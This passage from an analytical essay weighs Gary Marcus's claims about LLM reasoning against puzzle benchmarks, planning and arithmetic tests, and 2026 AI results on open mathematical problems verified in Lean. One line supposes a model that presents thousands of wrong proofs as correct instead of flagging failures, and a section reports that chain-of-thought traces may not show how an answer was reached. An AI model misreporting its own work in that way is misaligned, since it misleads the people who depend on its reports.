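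a = P(q/2, q/(2rc²))

where r measures the basic noise, q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong, and P is the regularized incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops quickly.

To test this on Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle and gave them a simple rule for finding each move. They shuffled the disc labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. The models' accuracy fell as c increased, much as the formula predicts. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse.

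The formula allows a sharper drop than a fixed error rate. With q = 2, a model that solved 80% of seven-disc puzzles would solve about 33% with eight, and a larger q would make the fall steeper. But a good fit doesn't prove the proposed cause. The formula also failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked once the researchers prescribed a method, so they suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, the model has something close to the defect Marcus describes.

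Sinha and colleagues found another way for errors to build up. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as more words came in. Plain LLMs made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Reasoning models did not have this problem, so it probably can't explain Apple's results for those models. Reasoning models could also keep going for much longer. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing more than 2,100 steps without an error, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, that would mean about one mistake every 3,000 steps.

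### A million moves, and a row of checkers

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each call to the model covered a single move, and the prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

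If the model is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³). At 99.9% accuracy per answer, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion moves. This assumes that the errors are independent, and discarding suspicious answers helped make them independent.

In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added discs. So a small LLM can apply the stated rule to a large tower about as well as to a small one, provided it handles one move at a time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only reproduce familiar solutions. But the researchers supplied the strategy. The model worked out each new position, while an ordinary program counted the votes and passed the winning position to the next call. The researchers showed how to build a reliable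 system around an unreliable model, which resembles Marcus's remedy more than it refutes it.

The same method works less well on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at a low reasoning setting. They gave the models a strategy that, unlike the one in Apple's prompt, picks out good moves. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. In Checker Jumping, they clustered on a few hard steps, where the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct those steps because the wrong answer wins. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each color, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

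The models usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new position incorrectly. Typically, o4-mini dropped one red checker from a long row of reds, while GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé connect this to transformers' known difficulty with copying long runs of identical symbols. They suggest that it might help to number the checkers, like the discs in Tower of Hanoi.

Having the models plan eight moves ahead and combining the predictions from neighboring positions raised o4-mini's score with 13 checkers from zero to 76%. So the model could often get past a hard step when it started from an earlier position. But a program that copied by rule would not lose a checker in the first place, and copying was the task Marcus began with in 1998.

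## Do the successes of reasoning models count against Marcus?

Apple's puzzles were only part of Marcus's case against reasoning models. In October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview, Marcus pointed to weaknesses in making long plans, multiplying large numbers and following the rules of chess. He later criticized o3's score on a set of visual puzzles and the models' results on brand-new contest problems. Newer models have improved on most of these tests, in some cases within months.

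### Old failures and newer models

The planning results came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocks World problems with up to five blocks, against 62.6% for the best plain LLM. When the researchers disguised the puzzle by renaming the actions, so that picking up a block became "attack", o1-preview solved 52.8%. It solved 37.3% when the new names were random strings. It also solved only about 24% of undisguised problems that needed 20 or more steps.

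The drop on disguised problems is better evidence for Marcus than GSM-Symbolic, where new names made no difference on average. But no plain LLM solved even 5% of the disguised problems, so o1-preview had gained some ability to plan without familiar words. A year later, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the tasks still lowered every model's score, though by less than in earlier tests.

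Multiplication shows a similar trend. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that GPT-4o struggled to multiply two numbers of more than four digits each, o1 struggled beyond about nine digits each, and o3-mini beyond about 13. Each model did better than the last, but all still had a limit, which fits Marcus's view.

The chess evidence was always weak, and Marcus himself called it anecdotal. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament between language models, beating Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. The best models could finish whole games, but some of the others still struggled to follow the rules. The organizers let models try again after an illegal move, and one model lost its match because it kept making illegal moves.

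In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. It scored 87.5% with much more computing power. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Marcus objected that OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the test's public examples, and that the result was not AGI. The first objection has some merit, since people don't need such training, but the scored puzzles were new to the model. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 90% at a small fraction of the cost.

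The contest results changed fastest. In April 2025, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed leading models' scores on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers had tested the models within hours of the contest, so there was little chance that the problems were in the training data. None of the first models tested earned 5% of the points. In June, Marcus cited this result again, along with results from LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of new programming problems. Every model scored zero in its hardest category.

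In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. In September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest. Both contests used new problems. The low scores in the spring were real, but they didn't show a lasting inability to solve unfamiliar problems.

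### What a chain of thought shows

Kambhampati also argues that a chain of thought need not show how a model reached its answer, and higher scores don't refute this. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), his group trained small transformers to solve mazes, using the step-by-step records of a standard search algorithm as the chain of thought. The trained models often gave a right answer after an invalid chain of thought. The researchers then trained new models with each maze paired with the record from a different maze. These models did about as well as the first ones, and sometimes better.

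So a sensible-looking trace is weak evidence that a model reasoned its way to the answer. But the argument also weakens Mirzadeh's point about the models' illogical process, since much of what Apple's researchers knew about that process came from the traces. If a trace can be nonsense while the answer is right, a muddled trace doesn't prove the computation was muddled. Small maze-solvers may also differ from large commercial models in this respect.

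### Does success with code count?

Alex Lawsen's reply to Apple included a small test that didn't require models to list every move. He asked several models to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and they generally got it right. Apple's researchers answered that access to tools doesn't improve a model's own reasoning. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher who reran Apple's Hanoi test, asked why anyone should judge a model without tools when people use them too.

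Marcus called such successes "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic and the models couldn't reliably solve the puzzles without it. He compared Apple's test to a calculus exam. The teacher already knows the integral and wants to find out whether the student understands integration, which an answer produced by software doesn't show. He added that a model may simply retrieve the right program, which helps less when the problem is new.

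The reply is fair on its own, since programs for Tower of Hanoi are in many textbooks and writing one shows little. But together, Marcus's replies make his position hard to refute. He takes a model's failure without code as evidence of the defect and its success with code as evidence for his remedy. If a bigger model succeeds without code, he says that its makers may have trained it on that problem and that outsiders can never know.

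Marcus also counts many kinds of systems as neurosymbolic. In Lawsen's test, the language model chose the variables and wrote the rule that calls itself on a smaller tower, while the interpreter only ran the program. A model that writes a correct new program has done much of the work with variables and rules itself, even if it needs an interpreter to run it. This weakens Marcus's claim about how language models work, though the need for an interpreter supports his claim about their reliability.

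Success on a previously unsolved problem would be a better test, because the model could not retrieve the answer. Open problems therefore bear directly on the software engineer Gorgi Kosev's claim, which Marcus quoted with approval in June 2025, that LLMs "are decent solvers of already solved problems".

### Open problems

In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. On October 6, the company posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased "internal frontier model".

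*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for a case that breaks a rule. Each result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the n variables meets all of them. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm needs time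 of at most

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of conditions. The ratio log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. It shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2 it is still about 0.9 for a billion variables, so the algorithm matters for theory and probably not for practice.

Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon published simpler proofs. Many other results in computer science had assumed that the hypothesis was true. A model that only repeated what experts had written would have been more likely to defend the hypothesis than to refute it, and no model could have copied the algorithm, because it didn't exist yet.

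Kosev's line is therefore no longer true of the best models. Marcus's narrower claims hold up somewhat better. A new proof is largely a new combination of known definitions, theorems and methods, and Marcus's 1998 proof did not settle how well networks combine familiar elements. A defender could still call the search for such combinations a kind of pattern matching, but that would no longer imply much of a limit if pattern matching can settle questions that experts couldn't settle for decades.

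### What the proof checkers did

Marcus's main reply concerns Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules. Lean also has commands that fill in routine steps, but the kernel only accepts or rejects a finished proof. Lean is symbolic in exactly the sense Marcus means.

Fewer than half of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned that such code is a useful sign of correctness only after further checks, including whether it proves what the paper claims. About 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code fail this check, according to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960,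 but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error.

A checker can certify a finished proof, correct a model while it searches, or supply the rewards in training. Lean certified many of the October results, and the withdrawn papers show why that matters. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far Lean did the other two jobs, because the company gave the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Even so, the models can write good proofs without a checker at hand, as they did at the 2025 Olympiad. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

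Lean played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean without a readable paper.

A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, which guards against bugs in Lean. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all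 175,187 files, which found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This division of labor is close to what Marcus and Kambhampati had recommended. Kambhampati's group proposed in 2024 that LLMs suggest plans and an external program accept or reject them. Without a checker, nobody would have trusted a proof of this length. But something other than the checker still had to propose the steps.

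### Marcus's response

The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method. He asked whether the model had written each proof in one go or had gone back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) with no generality.

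That is a reasonable position, and similar success outside mathematics would be evidence against it. He also said that nothing was known about the failure rate. Leech and colleagues partly answered this three days later, reporting that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and so had reported results on roughly 9% of them. What happened with the other 91% matters for reliability, because a model that flags its failures is much easier to trust than one that produces thousands of wrong proofs presented as correct, which someone else has to weed out.

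Marcus (2026) wrote in November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, that the proof was "truly, genuinely amazing", but he gave several reasons for caution about what it showed. An expert had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have produced the proof alone. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines built by people over years. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he described as brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

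Marcus is right that Claude had expert guidance. Alpöge found the starting ideas in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards the right analogy. But Alpöge has also said that Claude far outpaced him near the end, in a branch of the subject where he has little mastery. And while the Riemann proof may have needed an expert, many of the other open problems in OpenAI's October results did not. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt.

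The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude to write software and answer questions. Marcus cited the proof's length of 250,000 pages as a sign of inelegance. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge said the next day that this figure was a joke and he had padded the proof on purpose. The true length was about 60,000 pages. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. The original length is therefore poor evidence of brute force.

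The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. They may be right about what mathematicians want from a proof, but this doesn't support Marcus's view, because a system can reason formally in his sense without anyone understanding the result.

### Outside mathematics

Marcus's best remaining point is about verification. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. There is good reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and a computer can easily check a proof or a program but not a business strategy or a medical judgment. Models may therefore become very strong in fields with automatic checks and improve more slowly in others, even if they work without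 the checker after training.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That supports Marcus's doubts about how far the mathematical results generalize. But they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

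*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers wrote the questions based on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%.

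This is the kind of unreliability that Marcus has long described, and it persists in models from the same generation as those that solve open problems. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, though, because errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that misreads a picture may still reason well from that misreading. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text.

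Marcus is now less absolute about reliability than he was in 2024. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still says that the models lack reliability, but he accepts that one could argue that "things are improving". He questions whether they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars that companies are investing. That is an economic question, and the answer could be no even if the models reason well.
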